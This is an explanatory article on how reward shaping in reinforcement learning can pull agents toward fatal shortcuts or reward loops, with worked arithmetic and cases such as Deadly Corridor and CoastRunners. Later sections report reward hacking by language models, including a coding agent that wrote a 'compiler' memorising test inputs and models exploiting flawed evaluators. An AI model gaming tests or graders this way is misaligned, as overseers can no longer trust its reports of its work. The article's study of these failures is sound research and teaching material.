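# How reward shaping can pull a reinforcement-learning agent away from its primary objective, such as staying alive

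## What is reward shaping, and what does it mean to make survival the main objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards, such as a bonus for moving forward, so that the agent learns faster. The agent maximises the sum of all its rewards, and that sum doesn't separate rewards for the designer's main objective from the extra ones.

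The project log *1. Baseline* (2026) describes an agent trained on the first level of the shooting game Contra. Moving right through the whole level earned about 300 points, winning earned 100, and losing a life subtracted 20. In both test runs, the agent ran right, reached the boss at the end of the level and died there, with total rewards of 272 and 279. On the way, it walked into a capsule that added a little to its score and replaced its gun with one that is nearly useless against the boss.

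### A gridworld with one deadly square

A board with two rows of five squares can illustrate the basic terms. The agent starts at the left end of the top row, the goal is at the right end, and the middle square of that row is lava. The square the agent occupies is the *state*. The agent's *actions* are moves up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. The agent gets a *reward* of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. An *episode* is a single attempt from start to finish. The goal and the lava are *terminal states*, which means that entering either one ends the episode and no reward can follow. Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a standard teaching exercise, uses the same scheme with holes in the ice instead of lava.

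A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Its *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, give the usual formula, which for rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

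where γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The safe route on the board takes six moves: right, down, right, right, up, right. At γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9⁵, about 0.59. A policy that wanders and reaches the goal on the twentieth move gets about 0.14, and one that marches straight into the lava gets 0. The best, or *optimal*, policy is the one with the highest expected return.

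### Why designers add rewards

An untrained agent moves more or less at random. Even on this tiny board, it reaches the goal before the lava in only about one attempt in eleven. Every other attempt earns a reward of 0, whether the agent dies on its second move or one square short of the goal. In larger tasks, agents almost never succeed by chance. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game whose final achievement is so rare that rewarding it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. *Tev* (2026), a work on training agents for long tasks, reports an environment in which all 192 attempts ended with a reward of 0.

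Learning stalls when every attempt returns zero, because many training methods compare attempts and strengthen whatever the agent did in the better ones. *SpeechGym* (2026), a paper on training voice assistants, gives the example of four failed attempts with returns of 0, 0, 0 and 0, which give the learner no direction. If each successful use of a software tool adds 0.1 and each failed use subtracts 0.1, the same four attempts might return 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, and the learner can move toward the ones that got further.

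In symbols, the designer replaces the original reward R with

R′ = R + F

where F is the *shaping reward*. Summing R alone over an episode gives the *true return*; summing R′ gives the *shaped return*, which is the one the agent maximises.

Shaping sometimes speeds up learning that would succeed without it. In *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016), an agent finished a Super Mario level without shaping, because the coins and enemies that earn points tend to lie to Mario's right. With a bonus for Mario's position, it needed noticeably less training to finish the level. The Doom agent in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had a harder problem, since it had to find an enemy and hit it with a slow rocket to score a point. Its designers also rewarded it for picking up items and gave it small rewards for distance travelled, which stopped it from turning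 in circles.

The drawback of shaping, as Dharna and colleagues put it, is that it replaces the true objective with a proxy. Many high-scoring NetHack agents, trained on the game's score, stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no attempt to progress. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar problem with a language model trained to repair software. An all-or-nothing reward had given the model no signal to learn from, and adding points for editing files and running tests allowed training to continue. The model then made more edits and ran more tests without fixing the bugs.

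### How survival enters a reward function

Survival may be all the designer wants, or it may stand beside a task. Either way the designer has to turn it into numbers. Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments*, the scenario list for the Doom-based research platform ViZDoom, has several versions side by side. In Take Cover, where monsters throw fireballs at a player who can only sidestep, the agent earns an *alive bonus* of 1 for every tic of the game clock that it survives. Defend the Center has a *death penalty* of 1, against a reward of 1 for each monster killed. Health Gathering, with an acid floor that drains the player's health, has both: 1 per tic alive and −100 for death. (Deadly Corridor sets the same −100 against a reward for approaching a vest, and a player who runs straight for the vest dies on the way.)

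The lava tasks in MiniGrid, a family of gridworlds, have neither term. According to the Farama Foundation, touching the lava ends the episode with zero reward, so an agent that dies loses exactly the reward it would have earned by living.

An alive bonus of 1 per step, continued forever, is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 100 at γ = 0.99. An agent that dies loses up to that amount, even without an explicit penalty. If losing future reward is the only deterrent, its strength depends on what the agent can already do. For example, when only reaching the goal is rewarded, an agent that has never reached it expects 0 whether it stays alive or dies in the lava, so it has no reason yet to prefer either.

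Designers choose explicit penalties of very different sizes. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a robot car 500 for reaching the exit, −500 for a crash, and small rewards for movement at every step. The designers chose these values so that safety would dominate, which holds as long as the movement rewards do not add up to hundreds. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), a card-game agent gets 0.01 per floor climbed, 1 for a win and −0.1 for a death, so a death cancels the reward for climbing ten floors. Its designers do not claim that the policy with the highest shaped return also wins most often.

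These balances are easy to misjudge. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) gave the agent 0.5 for each step right, 100 for reaching the flag and −50 for dying, and put the total reward for walking through the level at about 49.5. But their best agent on the simplest version won essentially every game with an average return of 193.9. Subtracting 100 for the flag leaves about 94 for walking, nearly double the intended figure.

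Rewarding only survival may also be a poor way to teach it. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a library for running many game environments at once, Doom's living reward and death penalty hurt training in preliminary tests when used on their own, while rewards tied to game variables such as health and ammunition helped. By default, EnvPool adds 1 to the reward for a kill and subtracts 0.75 for a death.

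One safeguard is to keep the training reward separate from the final score. In an experiment in *ViZDoom* (2016), the agent had to survive on an acid floor by collecting medikits and avoiding poison. Its score was the number of tics it survived, up to 2,100. During training, the designers added 100 points for each medikit and subtracted 100 for each vial of poison, but they left both out of the final score. If they had included them, collecting 21 medikits would have added as much to the score as surviving all 2,100 tics.

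### Survival as a probability

In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) objected that almost all earlier work on survival relied on hand-made rewards, which do not guarantee survival behaviour. Yoshida instead defined the objective as choosing the policy that maximises the probability that the agent stays alive through the next T steps.

To turn this into a reward, Yoshida used the logarithm of the chance of surviving the current step:

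rₜ = log P(Aₜ₊₁ = 1 | sₜ)

The chance of surviving a whole sequence of states is the product of the chances at each step. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards. A step with no risk of death earns 0, a step with a 1% risk earns about −0.01, and a step with a 50% risk earns about −0.69.

The reward matches the original objective closely but not exactly, because the average of logarithms is not the same as the logarithm of the average. Suppose one policy always gives a 50% chance of survival, while another leads half the time to certain survival and half the time to a 10% chance. The second keeps the agent alive more often, 55% against 50%, but its average log reward is lower, −1.15 against −0.69, so the reward favours the first. Yoshida's derivation accounts for this difference by having the agent maximise a lower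 bound on the log of the survival probability.

Yoshida tested the reward on a 3×3 grid with food, poison and a battery that drained by 1% per step. The chance of survival was highest with the battery at 60% and fell above and below that level, and eating poison halved that chance. An agent acting at random could not live beyond about 25 steps. The trained agent lived longer as training went on, kept its battery near 60% and ate no poison in the median test episode, although the reward had no term for food.

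This demonstration used a very small problem and left two difficulties unresolved. Someone has to supply the survival probability for every state, and Yoshida wrote it by hand for the experiment. The rewards are also never positive, and episodes ended at death, so an agent could stop the negative rewards by dying. The agent did not exploit this, presumably because the penalties for staying alive were almost zero when it managed its battery well. Yoshida also concedes that an agent might learn faster from a different reward.

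### A wrong optimum or failed learning

That concession points to two kinds of failure. Either the reward function gives the highest return to a fatal or useless policy, or it gives the highest return to the right policy but the agent does not find that policy. The gridworld can show both. The table lists undiscounted returns for three policies, first under the task reward and then under two shaped versions of it.

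| Policy | Task reward only | Plus 0.1 per move right, −0.1 per move left | Plus a further −0.5 per step in the bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight right, into the lava | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Safe route to the goal | 1 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer might add the bottom-row penalty to keep the agent on the goal's row, but with that penalty the agent gets the highest total reward by entering the lava. More training or better exploration will only make it do so more reliably, so the designer needs to change the reward.

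With the rightward bonus alone, the safe route is best by a wide margin, but an agent can still miss it. At the second square, moving right again earns an immediate 0.1, while the detour downward earns nothing immediately. An agent that settles on the 0.1 before it has explored the detour keeps walking into the lava. Learning can also stall at a *local optimum*, a policy that small changes cannot improve although a better one exists. The remedies are changes to how the agent learns, such as how much it explores, where its episodes start, and which algorithm it uses. More shaping may also help, provided the right policy still earns the most total reward.

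If the designer can write down or demonstrate the desired behaviour, comparing its return with the agent's under the training reward does much to show whether the reward or the learning is at fault. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and never finished the race. It scored on average 20% more than human players, so the fault was in the score rather than the learning. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intention.

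Ponnock and Ho's Mario experiment had the opposite result. On the same level with the same reward function, SARSA, an algorithm that keeps a table of values, won 100% of its games, while DQN, which estimates the values with a neural network, won 10.6%. SARSA's average return was 193.9 and DQN's was 13.0. The reward plainly favoured winning, but DQN did not learn to win reliably. Ponnock and Ho attribute this to a training memory with too many deaths in it. In the next version of the level, which added small rewards for hitting blocks, DQN won 93.4% of its games. They credit the added rewards, but that version also showed the agent more of its surroundings, so we can't tell which change caused the improvement.

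Extra reward does not always fix failed learning, even when it is as informative as a reward can be. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a trading game with a known best policy, using the exact solution to build a shaping reward that leaves the order of policies unchanged. Over five matched pairs of runs with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. The agents still did not reliably find the best policy. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) explain why preserving the best policy does not ensure that an agent learns it. Potential-based shaping, a form proved to preserve the best policy, adds a fixed amount to the discounted return of a whole episode, but PPO learns from step-by-step rewards and short sums of them.

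The Contra agent is a borderline case between a flawed reward and a failure to learn. A clean win would have earned it about 300 points for distance and 100 for winning, plus the score, well above the 272 and 279 it got when it died. By that measure, the reward was sound and the agent failed to learn how to win. But the developer trained it with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and the fatal weapon swap came hundreds of steps before the boss fight. Over 300 steps, a win bonus of 100 shrinks to about 5 and the penalty for losing a life to 1, while the agent got the capsule's few points immediately. The developer left the rewards unchanged but planned to let the agent fire while moving and to start about half of its training episodes near the boss.

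## When is a bonus large enough to make dying worthwhile?

In the Contra example, a few immediate points could outweigh a death hundreds of steps ahead. If the risk of death is constant, a designer can calculate exactly how large a bonus must be for this to happen, using only the chance of dying on each step, the death penalty, the reward for staying safe and the discount factor.

### The break-even bonus

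Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies. The safe policy earns a reward of s on every step and never leads to death. The risky policy earns b on every step, but each step kills the agent with probability p. Death ends the episode and incurs a one-time penalty D.

Let V be the expected discounted return of the risky policy. On the first step the agent earns b and pays pD on average. With probability 1 − p it survives, and it then faces the same prospects one step later, discounted by γ. So

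V = b − pD + γ(1 − p)V

and solving for V gives

V = (b − pD) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The safe policy is the same case without the risk, so it is worth s/(1 − γ). The two policies are worth the same when the extra reward for taking the risk, m = b − s, equals

m = p × (D + γs/(1 − γ))

The part in brackets is the total loss from a death, which is the penalty D plus the future rewards the agent gives up. Multiplying that loss by p gives the average loss per step from taking the risk. If the bonus exceeds this average loss, the risky policy has the higher return.

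For example, Doom's Health Gathering scenario gives an agent a reward of 1 per step alive and −100 for dying. A hypothetical movement bonus could be added that the agent collects only by running, at a 1% risk of death per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, which *ViZDoom* uses in its first experiment and describes as an arbitrary choice, the agent loses 199 by dying, made up of the 100 penalty and 99 in future rewards. The break-even bonus is 1% of that, or 1.99 per step.

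With a bonus of 2, running is worth 100.5 and staying safe is worth 100. With a bonus of 3, running is worth 151 and staying safe is still worth 100. The running agent lives for 100 steps on average, and half of its episodes end within 69 steps. The safe agent would live forever, so a designer who wanted survival would much prefer it.

In the formula, the break-even bonus is proportional to the risk, so even a small bonus can be dangerous. At a 0.1% risk of death per step, a bonus of 0.2 is enough to make the risk worthwhile. The agent may collect the bonus on every step, while the penalty of 100 applies only once, and with a small probability on any given step.

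At a 1% risk, raising the penalty by 100 raises the break-even bonus by only 1, so a designer who wants to offer a movement bonus of 5 needs a penalty above 401. Solving the equation for p gives the indifference point, the level of risk at which both policies are equally good for the agent. A later section applies this to published rewards for driving. These calculations assume that staying alive has positive value for the agent. If s is negative, as it is under a step penalty, avoiding future steps counts in favour of dying.

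### How discounting cheapens death

Most of the loss from dying in this example depends on the discount factor γ, which determines how much lost future rewards count. The table changes only γ and keeps the reward of 1 per step, the penalty of 100 and the 1% risk.

| Discount factor | Future rewards lost | Full price of a death | Break-even bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 109 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 199 | 1.99 |
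| 0.999 | 999 | 1,099 | 10.99 |

Lowering the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts what the agent loses by dying by more than four fifths. A bonus of 5 would be harmless at 0.999 but would make the agent run to its death at 0.99. At 0.999, the explicit penalty is less than a tenth of the loss, and the rest is the alive bonus the agent would have collected. At 0.9, the alive bonus is less than a tenth of the loss and the penalty is the rest.

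Discounting also shrinks a penalty that comes long after the fatal action, as in the Contra example. A 100-point penalty that arrives 100 steps later counts as about 37 points at γ = 0.99 and about 90 at γ = 0.999.

Discounting can make an agent prefer a fatal policy even when the safe one would earn more total reward. Health Gathering episodes last at most 2,100 steps. Without discounting, an agent that stays safe for the whole episode collects 2,100, while a running agent collects 100 times its movement bonus on average, since its 100 steps of alive bonus and its death penalty cancel out. Running therefore earns more only if the bonus exceeds 21. But an agent trained with γ = 0.99 also learns to run when the bonus is between 2 and 21, which a designer who checks the reward by adding up totals will miss.

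Raising γ can help, but it makes returns harder to estimate from experience because they then depend on events much further ahead. γ also usually applies once per decision, so two agents with the same rewards and the same γ can behave differently if they make decisions at different rates. In *ViZDoom*, agents that repeated each action over several tics of the game clock generally learned faster and more smoothly. If the agent in the example decides only on every fourth tic, with γ still at 0.99, it looks ahead four times as many tics and the break-even bonus rises to about 5 per tic.

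An agent that dies can lose no more than the penalty for dying and its own future rewards, however much its death harms the designer. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) calls this limited liability. The paper studies agents that have a budget that rises and falls with their rewards, and that must stop when the budget reaches zero.

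In an example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an AI assistant tracks a user's satisfaction, which stands at 10, and the user leaves if it falls to 0. A moderately detailed answer gains 10 points with 90% probability and otherwise loses 20. An extremely detailed answer gains 10 with 95% probability and otherwise loses 100. If losses count in full, the moderate answer is better, with an average gain of 7 points against 4.5. But either loss ends the conversation, so the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has. With losses capped at 10, the extreme answer is better, with an average gain of 9 against 8. This calculation assumes that only one exchange remains. When more lie ahead, the assistant also has future rewards to lose, and the researchers show that this can push it toward caution instead.

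### Deadly Corridor

The Doom scenario Deadly Corridor is a useful test of this arithmetic because its designers meant it to pit a goal against survival. Six monsters line a corridor with a green vest at the far end. According to the Farama Foundation, the agent earns reward equal to the distance it moves toward the vest, loses the same amount for moving away, and loses 100 for dying. A copy of the scenario's settings, *slm_lab/env/vizdoom/cfgs/deadly_corridor.cfg*, leaves the reward for staying alive at 0, so an agent that stands still earns nothing.

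*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) gives the corridor's length as about 1,300 units. The death penalty cancels the reward for crossing only about one thirteenth of that distance. An agent that runs forward and dies after d units has a return of d − 100, so it does better than an agent that stands still whenever it covers more than 100 units before dying.

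Published descriptions disagree about whether the agent earns a reward for reaching the vest at the end. Moodley and colleagues list a further 1,000 for it, but the Farama Foundation's list leaves it out. The training results suggest that the reward exists. Moodley and colleagues report an average score of 16.17 for their best agent, out of a maximum of 22. These scores appear to be in hundreds, since the corridor and the vest together are worth 2,300, and an agent could not average about 1,600 from distance alone, which is worth only 1,300. The Farama Foundation's list may omit the vest reward because some ViZDoom rewards are in the map's own script rather than in the settings file. The distance reward must be one of these, because the settings file contains only the death penalty and the unused living reward, and whoever wrote the list could easily have missed another.

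The vest reward makes a difference to which policy is best. Suppose a dashing agent covers 10 units per step and dies halfway down the corridor, while a careful agent kills the monsters and takes 300 steps to reach the vest at an even pace. (The speeds are invented, and the rewards are those above.)

| Policy | Return without discounting | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
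| Dash and die halfway | 550 | 427 |
| Fight through, no vest reward | 1,300 | 412 |
| Fight through, 1,000 for the vest | 2,300 | 462 |

Without discounting, fighting through is best with or without the vest reward, and an agent that keeps dashing to its death has failed to learn. At γ = 0.99 and with no vest reward, the dash has the highest return, so the reward function has the wrong optimum and more training will only make the agent dash more reliably. Adding the vest reward makes fighting through the best option again, but only by a small margin, because 1,000 points received after 300 steps are discounted to about 50. If the agent took slightly longer to fight through, the dash would have the higher return even with the vest reward.

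Even where fighting through is the best strategy, an agent may not discover it, because a beginner fights badly. Suppose an agent that stops to fight and loses dies after 200 units, for a return of 100. Ignoring discounting, fighting then has a higher expected return than the dash only if it succeeds at least 37.5% of the time without the vest reward, or about 20.5% of the time with it. A beginner that wins one fight in twenty gets a lower return from fighting than from running, so training reinforces running. The dash is therefore a local optimum, and the vest reward roughly halves the success rate an agent needs to escape it.

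Some agents do reach the vest. Moodley and colleagues trained one with APPO, a version of PPO that runs many copies of the game in parallel, for 200 million frames until its rewards levelled off. They then used recordings of its play to train the imitating agents whose scores appear above. Two other published APPO agents, *doom deadly corridor 2222* and *doom deadly corridor 3333*, averaged 19.24 and 16.67, apparently on the same scale. Their scores varied widely, by 7.44 and 9.37, which would fit agents that usually reach the vest but sometimes die early.

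In the online discussion *Reproducing the paper result of doom_deadly_corridor in VizDoom*, a user of the same software who had planned to train for 500 million steps could not match a published result. The respondent attributed this to an early local optimum and pointed out that the untrained agent almost never saw higher rewards than it ended up with: "RL can't learn a behavior it's never able to observe." The respondent also remembered results in this scenario varying a lot from run to run.

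Making the corridor easier at first is a common remedy, but it can teach the agent a bad habit. *doom neuron*, which trains agents on five increasingly difficult versions of the corridor, warns that agents may learn on the first four to run straight toward the armour, which works badly on the fifth. Running for the armour isn't fatal on an easy level, so nothing the agent experiences there discourages it.

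Removing the distance reward removes the incentive to dash, but also the guidance toward the vest. In *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events*, Justesen and Risi (2018) gave 100 for the vest, −100 for death and nothing for progress. Reaching the vest alive was then clearly the best outcome, but an agent trained for 10 million steps with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, scored 0 in all 100 test episodes. They trained a second agent with the same algorithm but rewarded it for events such as moving, shooting, killing monsters and picking up items, with larger rewards for events that had been rare in recent episodes. It learned to kill all six monsters and averaged 40.

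So the first agent missed a much better policy. We can't tell whether it stood still or died. The second agent's scores had a standard deviation of 49, as 40 scores of 100 and 60 of 0 would, so either its failures did not end in death or the reported scores leave out the death penalty. Justesen and Risi also trained each agent only once, and a second run might have gone differently in a scenario this variable.

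### Do better learners fare worse?

A better learner gets closer to the highest return available. This helps when the policy the designer wants earns that return, because the agent is more likely to escape a local optimum and find it. But when a fatal policy earns the highest return, a better learner is more likely to die. A poor learner might survive under the same reward because it never learns to collect the bonus.

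Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the best-known early test of this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed reward functions for four simulations: highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and then scored them on the intended ones. To vary the agents' ability, they changed neural network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and sometimes also changed training length or the precision of observations and actions.

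In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. One traffic agent, for example, controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the other cars. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the stopped cars' passengers stuck.

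The evidence that more capable agents exploit bad rewards more is weaker for the kind of error in this section, though this result is often used as a general warning. An oversized movement bonus is a case of *misweighting*, where the reward contains the right aims in the wrong proportions. Four of the nine rewards were of this kind, and only one of them, which penalised lane changes too lightly, led larger networks to do worse. Of the other five, which measured the wrong quantity or covered only part of the road network, four led larger networks to do worse.

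One misweighted reward that caused no trouble in the test of network size did cause trouble when training ran longer. In this version of Riverraid, the true reward was for staying alive as long as possible while moving smoothly, and the training reward gave too little weight to smoothness. The two rewards rose together at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the training reward kept rising. This is probably because early progress, such as learning not to crash, increased both rewards, while later gains came from giving up smoothness. Since both rewards favoured survival, the agent was sacrificing something else for survival rather than the reverse.

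Ability was plainly helpful in another version of the game. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived for much longer and so scored more points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents instead found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it is perfectly safe and scores nothing.)

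A designer can't easily rule out these problems by checking that the flawed and true rewards usually agree. The two had a clear positive correlation in most of the cases tested, including some that went wrong. The correlation is measured on behaviour the agent has shown so far, and a more capable agent may behave in ways that make the rewards diverge.

The break-even formula shows how such a change can happen suddenly. Take the earlier example with a movement bonus of 3, a penalty of 100 and γ = 0.99, where staying safe is worth 100. For a clumsy agent that runs a 2% risk of dying per step, running is worth only 67, so it stays safe and lives indefinitely. Once practice cuts the risk to 1%, running is worth 151, so the agent switches and lives for 100 steps on average. It dies sooner because its greater skill has made running worth the risk. The switch comes at a risk of about 1.5%, and nothing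 in the agent's earlier behaviour would reveal it. If the agent keeps improving until the risk is 0.1%, it will live for 1,000 steps on average, so under a single reward function, more skill can either shorten or lengthen the agent's life.

Recent work on language models has found both patterns. Designers often want a model to reason briefly as well as correctly, so they reward short answers or penalize long ones. Models trained this way often become less accurate. *DLER* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, attributes this to the training method rather than the reward weights. Its researchers kept the simplest possible penalty, which cuts off answers at a length limit, and corrected problems in the training, including biased estimates of which answers were better than average and a loss of variety in the model's attempts. The resulting models shortened their answers by more than 70%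 and were more accurate than all the earlier models in the comparison.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), by contrast, solved the problem by changing the reward. When the researchers rewarded brevity in wrong answers as well as correct ones, the model became less accurate, and its answers were longer than when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers. They explain that a short wrong answer could earn about as much as a long correct one. A short correct answer presumably still earned the most, but a model that couldn't yet give one would get nearly as much reward for a worthless answer as for a real attempt, which resembles the difficulty in Deadly Corridor.

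Evidence from coding models on the effect of ability is also mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with some tests visible to the agent and others hidden from it. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for stronger models, but it never disappeared. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

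This is some evidence against the idea that more capable agents always exploit a flawed measure more. The comparison is imperfect because a model can also fail the hidden tests when it can't write a working program, which happens more often with weaker models. For every tenfold increase in the length of the code, the gap in the worst tenth of cases grew by about 27 percentage points. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

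Other recent results are closer to those of Pan and colleagues. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one training environment, only models above a certain size began to exploit a flawed evaluator, and they did so once they could also predict what it would accept. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern without further training the language model. The researchers drew many answers from a model and kept the one that an imperfect scoring model rated highest. As the number of answers grew, true quality often rose and then fell, and in some cases it fell from the start.

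## How can an agent collect a position or movement bonus without end?

A bonus can also pull an agent away from its task without putting it in danger, if the agent can earn the bonus, undo what it did and earn it again. In the lava gridworld, the agent received 0.1 for each move right and lost 0.1 for each move left, so stepping back and forth gained it almost nothing. If the designer removes the penalty for moving left, an agent with γ = 0.99 that steps between the first two squares forever has a return of 5.0. The safe route to the goal has a return of only 1.3, including its four bonuses for moving right.

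### The value of a loop

The same problem arises on any map where the agent earns a reward for getting closer to a goal and loses nothing for moving away. Khabibullaev and Dandekar analyse a bonus of this kind:

F = max(0, progress)

Progress here is how much a step reduces the distance to the goal. On a step away from the goal, progress is negative and the bonus is 0.

Suppose the agent follows a path that ends where it began. Its distance to the goal is the same at the end as at the start, so the decreases in distance add up to the same amount as the increases. The agent is rewarded for the decreases but not penalized for the increases, so its bonus for one lap is half the total change in distance, counting increases and decreases alike as positive. It therefore earns a bonus on any lap where the distance changes.

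If a lap takes L steps, the second lap counts γᴸ times as much as the first, the third γ²ᴸ times as much, and so on. Adding up the series gives

value of looping forever = (bonus per lap) / (1 − γᴸ)

This is an upper limit, which the agent reaches only if the whole bonus comes on the first step of each lap.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar work through an example on a MiniGrid board where the start and the goal are about 8.5 cells apart in a straight line. They scale the bonus so that covering this distance earns 1, so one cell is worth at most 0.118. The agent can only move in the direction it faces, so going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions: forward, two turns, forward, two turns. At γ = 0.99, repeating this loop forever is worth up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0.

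That rivals the reward for reaching the goal, which is 1 minus a deduction for time taken. An agent that arrives after 20 of the 324 steps allowed gets 0.94. If it is one cell away and facing the goal, stepping in ends the episode and earns about 1.06, which is the 0.94 plus a last bonus of 0.118. Turning round, stepping away and coming back, over and over, earns about 1.9, so the agent does better by never finishing, even when it is one step from the goal. The time limit reduces the 1.9 by only about 5%.

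A smaller bonus weakens this incentive but may not remove it. Halving the bonus would bring the value of the two-cell loop just below that of finishing. Where there is room, though, the agent can back off three cells before returning, so it spends less of its time turning. At half the original bonus, this longer loop is still worth about 1.7, compared with 1.0 for finishing. The designer would have to know the highest-value loop on the map to choose a safe bonus.

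The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's training runs with this bonus. In episodes that ran out of time, it collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses before discounting. Going back and forth between two cells for 324 steps would have earned at most 6.4, so the agent must have found longer loops.

A higher discount factor discouraged risky running in the earlier examples, but it also makes looping more attractive because future laps count for more. Without a time limit, the two-cell loop is worth up to 0.25 at γ = 0.9, 2.0 at γ = 0.99 and 19.7 at γ = 0.999. A designer who raises γ to discourage fatal shortcuts may therefore get an agent that loops instead.

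### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a racing boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, an agent gets 40 metres closer to a goal outside the circle and then 40 metres further away. If the reward is proportional to progress, the agent earns the reward for 40 metres of progress on every lap.

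Randløv and Alstrøm also point out that a bicycle is very stable when ridden in circles of a certain size. The agent had to stay upright and reach the goal, and circling kept it upright while still earning the reward tied to the goal. Poor steering may have contributed too. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, mentions an earlier reinforcement-learning rider, apparently this one, that needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride straight.

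Some later accounts change the details. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that rode in small circles and earned infinite reward for moving near the goal. In Randløv and Alstrøm's account, the agent circled the start, and with any discount factor below 1 the return is finite. In both versions, the repair is to make the agent lose as much for riding away from the goal as it gains for riding closer, so that a full circle earns nothing overall before discounting.

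The soccer robot, which Forbes and colleagues credit to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, did not need to travel to collect its bonus. It received a reward for touching the ball, and it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate rapidly, touching it again and again. Touching the ball is useful in soccer because of what the player does next, but the robot received the reward whatever it did next. Such a short loop also yields especially high reward, since the agent can repeat it many times in an episode.

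Ng, Harada and Russell's general remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each situation a value, called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in that value. With this method, a robot that gains reward by reaching the ball loses about the same amount when it leaves. A later section explains why this removes profitable loops.

Newer soccer robots have rewards that reduce the incentive to vibrate beside the ball. In *HierKick* (2026), the approach reward is the part of the robot's velocity that points toward the ball. The reward is negative when the robot moves away and switches off once it is near the ball, so walking back and forth gains nothing overall. But the formula uses the velocity the controller commands, so a robot pushing against an obstacle could in principle keep earning the reward without getting any closer.

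*Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) describes a reward for how fast the ball moves toward the opponent's goal. A robot that only vibrates against the ball would earn little. The designers also capped this reward at 6.0 to stop the robot from exploiting it with excessively fast kicks.

The boat in CoastRunners, the racing game mentioned earlier, had no added shaping reward. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers trained the agent on the game's own score because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course.

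The agent circled in the lagoon, timing each lap to reach the three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), describes these points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. They did act as a shaping reward, since hitting targets was supposed to go along with racing. A designer who has added a faulty bonus can delete it and return to the original reward. That fix wasn't available in CoastRunners, because the points were the original reward and the agent would have had nothing to learn from without them.

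OpenAI suggested three ways to specify the real goal: learning from demonstrations by human players, most of whom would try to finish; having people evaluate some episodes; or learning a common-sense reward from many similar games. It did not report testing any of them on the boat. The most direct fix would be to reward progress around the course, penalize going backwards by the same amount, and give a large reward for finishing.

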